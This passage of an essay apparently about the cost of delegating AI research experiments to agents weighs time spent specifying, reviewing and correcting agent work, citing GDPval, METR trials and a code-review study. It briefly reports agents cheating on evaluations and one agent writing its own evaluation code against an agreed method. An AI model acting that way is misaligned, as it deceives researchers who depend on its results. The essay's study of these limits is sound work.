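The exhaustive document starts to save more time than the careful page at 22 experiments. Reuse also makes smaller tasks worth delegating. Delegating a single five-hour experiment wasn't worthwhile, but delegating two with the careful page is, because it takes 3.5 hours per experiment. With the short note, delegation never takes less than seven hours per experiment, because the time goes into reviews and repairs.

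That last result slightly understates the case for the short note, since the director would presumably keep the repairs. After enough repairs, the note would become a careful page, though the director would have reviewed more failed runs by then.

Repetition also lets the director measure the agent's reliability. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI work, about 60 consecutive checked runs without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. At an hour per review, that takes 60 hours, which a director planning hundreds of similar runs might well think worthwhile but which makes no sense for a single experiment. The reviews also have to be thorough, because a missed substitution would count as a success.

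### How long checking takes in practice

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) published a model much like this one, with measured inputs, in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and analysed 220 of them. Experts estimated that they needed 404 minutes per task on average, and another expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its work to the human version 39% of the time.

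If an expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is better than their own work would be, the expected time is the model's time plus the review time, divided by the win rate:

(4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

That is 1.39 times faster than working alone. If the expert tries the AI once and redoes any failure by hand, the gain falls to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, both approaches were slower than working alone. Checking and redoing the work used up nearly all of the 90-fold speedup.

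These figures are too pessimistic in some ways. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models do better. The win rate is also a strict standard, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human's. Lijo therefore gives a range. If every failure needs a full redo, the work goes 1.12 times as fast, and if fixing failures takes no time, it goes 3.56 times as fast. A better model can't raise the upper figure much, because review alone takes 27% of the expert's time. Specifying and reviewing also limit the speedup from the careful page in our model. Even with a perfect agent, the director spends four hours specifying and one reviewing, so a 16-hour experiment can go at most 3.2 times as fast.

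The *GDPval* figures understate the work of specification because they leave out the time it takes to write a prompt. The prompts were detailed, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* repeats the calculation for GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and estimates a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. It assumes an hour for review and, by implication, about an hour for writing the prompt. If review took the measured 109 minutes instead, the saving would be a little over two hours.

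Reviewing a finished document is probably easier than reviewing an experiment, where the important evidence may be anywhere among thousands of steps. None of these studies timed people as they specified experiments for research agents or checked the results.

When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, people may review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that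 received a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review tools covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

Output per developer doubled, and He and colleagues cautiously attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The company did not reverse changes at a higher rate, but research might not go as well with less review. Developers reverse a change when they notice that it has broken something, whereas a weak baseline can go unnoticed because it doesn't break anything.

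Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance or closure than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size. This elapsed time includes waiting, and AI may have written the harder changes. But the result provides no evidence that AI-written code takes less of a reviewer's time.

### Interventions during a run

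The model assumes that the director leaves the agent alone between the specification and the review, but OpenAI's own researchers often intervene. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

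Half the runs would not necessarily have failed without intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. The figure excludes failed tasks and those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Still, it suggests that a realistic model needs another term for supervision, which would count against delegation most on long runs.

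By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if the researchers did nothing but specify, supervise and review, they would have about 2.6 hours for each day of agent work. They have less than that because they also do other work.

One researcher described a case of delegation that went well. The researcher gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an idea for a prompting experiment. The agent simplified the idea into a testable design, wrote the code, made 400 calls to models and analysed the answers. This took about a day, including roughly two hours in which the researcher made the main design decisions and caught several errors. For example, the agent wrote its own evaluation code even though the two had agreed on a different method. Only one of the eight agents that evaluated the answers noticed a data problem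 affecting 68% of the runs.

This is an anecdote, and the two hours are the researcher's own estimate. We can't tell from it how long the experiment would have taken by hand, or whether the researcher missed any errors. A substitution could most easily have entered at the agent's first step, when it simplified the idea. Still, two hours for a day's experiment is a better ratio than any in our table for a single experiment, so the model's inputs may be too high for small projects.

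### Total time with and without AI

A more direct approach is to time people doing similar tasks with and without AI. The research organisation METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

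METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. The true savings were probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. This problem will be common in research, where runs last for hours.

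*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) sensibly counts setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction as part of an expert's time with AI. It also counts waiting for the AI, which is fair for a task of a few minutes but would greatly overstate the time the director spends on a 14-hour experiment left to run overnight.

Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In METR's first trial, each task was done only once, with AI either allowed or not allowed, so nobody knows which tasks AI sped up. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. A director therefore can't use the average to decide whether to delegate a particular experiment.

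People's estimates of how much time AI saves them are much less reliable than measured times. The developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

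The difference between speed and value matters for H in our model. If a director runs a 16-hour experiment only because an agent makes it easy, the director has spent 5.5 hours on an extra result that may not be worth having, and delegation has not saved 16 hours.

### Does the hard part remain?

Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in AI alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their nine agents did 800 hours of work for about $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The researchers also say, without giving figures, that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. In our model, S (the time spent on specification) is large here, but the researchers spend it once and the agents then do hundreds of hours of work.

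The opposing view is that designing the evaluation has always been the hard part. Someone has to decide what to measure and what counts as a fair comparison, and anticipate how an agent might cheat. Anthropic's researchers worked hard on all of this and still didn't foresee how their agents would cheat. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Its agents spent only a tiny fraction of their output on high-level planning. One Useful Thing makes a similar point about management in general, that with workers now abundant, the scarce skill is knowing what to ask for.

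Both views can be right, since a bottleneck can move to the hardest part of the work. In practice, they disagree about how much of a researcher's time that part already takes. If design and review take 4 hours of a 16-hour experiment and agents do everything else perfectly, the researcher can run four times as many experiments. If design and review take 10 hours, the researcher can run only 1.6 times as many. No study above measured this share, and it must vary a lot between projects.

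A reader of One Useful Thing objected that its model treats repeated delegation as pure inefficiency, when explaining an idea and evaluating the results often lead to a better plan. If design is the hard part, a director who works out which baseline would be fair has made progress on the research, even if the agent's first run is useless. The director would also have had to choose a baseline when working alone, so some of S is already part of H. The time delegation adds is the time spent writing down things the director already knows.

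Agents can do some of that writing, as one did for *Into the Unknown* before the scientists made their 112 edits. They can't as easily make directors' decisions for them, because replacing a phrase like "vast majority" with a definite threshold takes little typing but a good deal of knowledge.

The evidence favours Wen and colleagues for problems like theirs, where an objective measure lets one evaluation guide hundreds of hours of work. In most research, choosing the measure is part of the problem. For that research, I think the opposing view is closer to the truth, and faster experiments will help less than we would expect from the number of experiments.

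### Work that is worth delegating

The best experiments to delegate to an agent are those that the director will repeat, can check easily and already knows how to measure. Running an established sycophancy test on every new model is a good example. The director writes the specification once, can compare each result with earlier ones, and soon learns how often the agent makes mistakes. Searching for better training settings can also work well if the final score comes from a test that the agent can't see.

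How much AI helps also depends on the codebase. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was statistically uncertain. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. An agent may similarly do better in a tidy research codebase than in one that depends on years of undocumented decisions.

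A one-off study of a disputed concept is a poor candidate for delegation. If the director wants to know whether steering makes a model more honest, most of the work is deciding what honesty means and which tests would show it. The specification would be long, the director might never reuse it, and checking the result would mean reading the code closely. It would make more sense to delegate parts of the study, such as preparing the data or running a comparison the director has already designed.

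A vague instruction is still fine when a wrong answer would do little harm. If the director just wants to see whether a steering vector has any effect, a short note and a quick look at the output may be enough, as long as they run a proper experiment before relying on the result.
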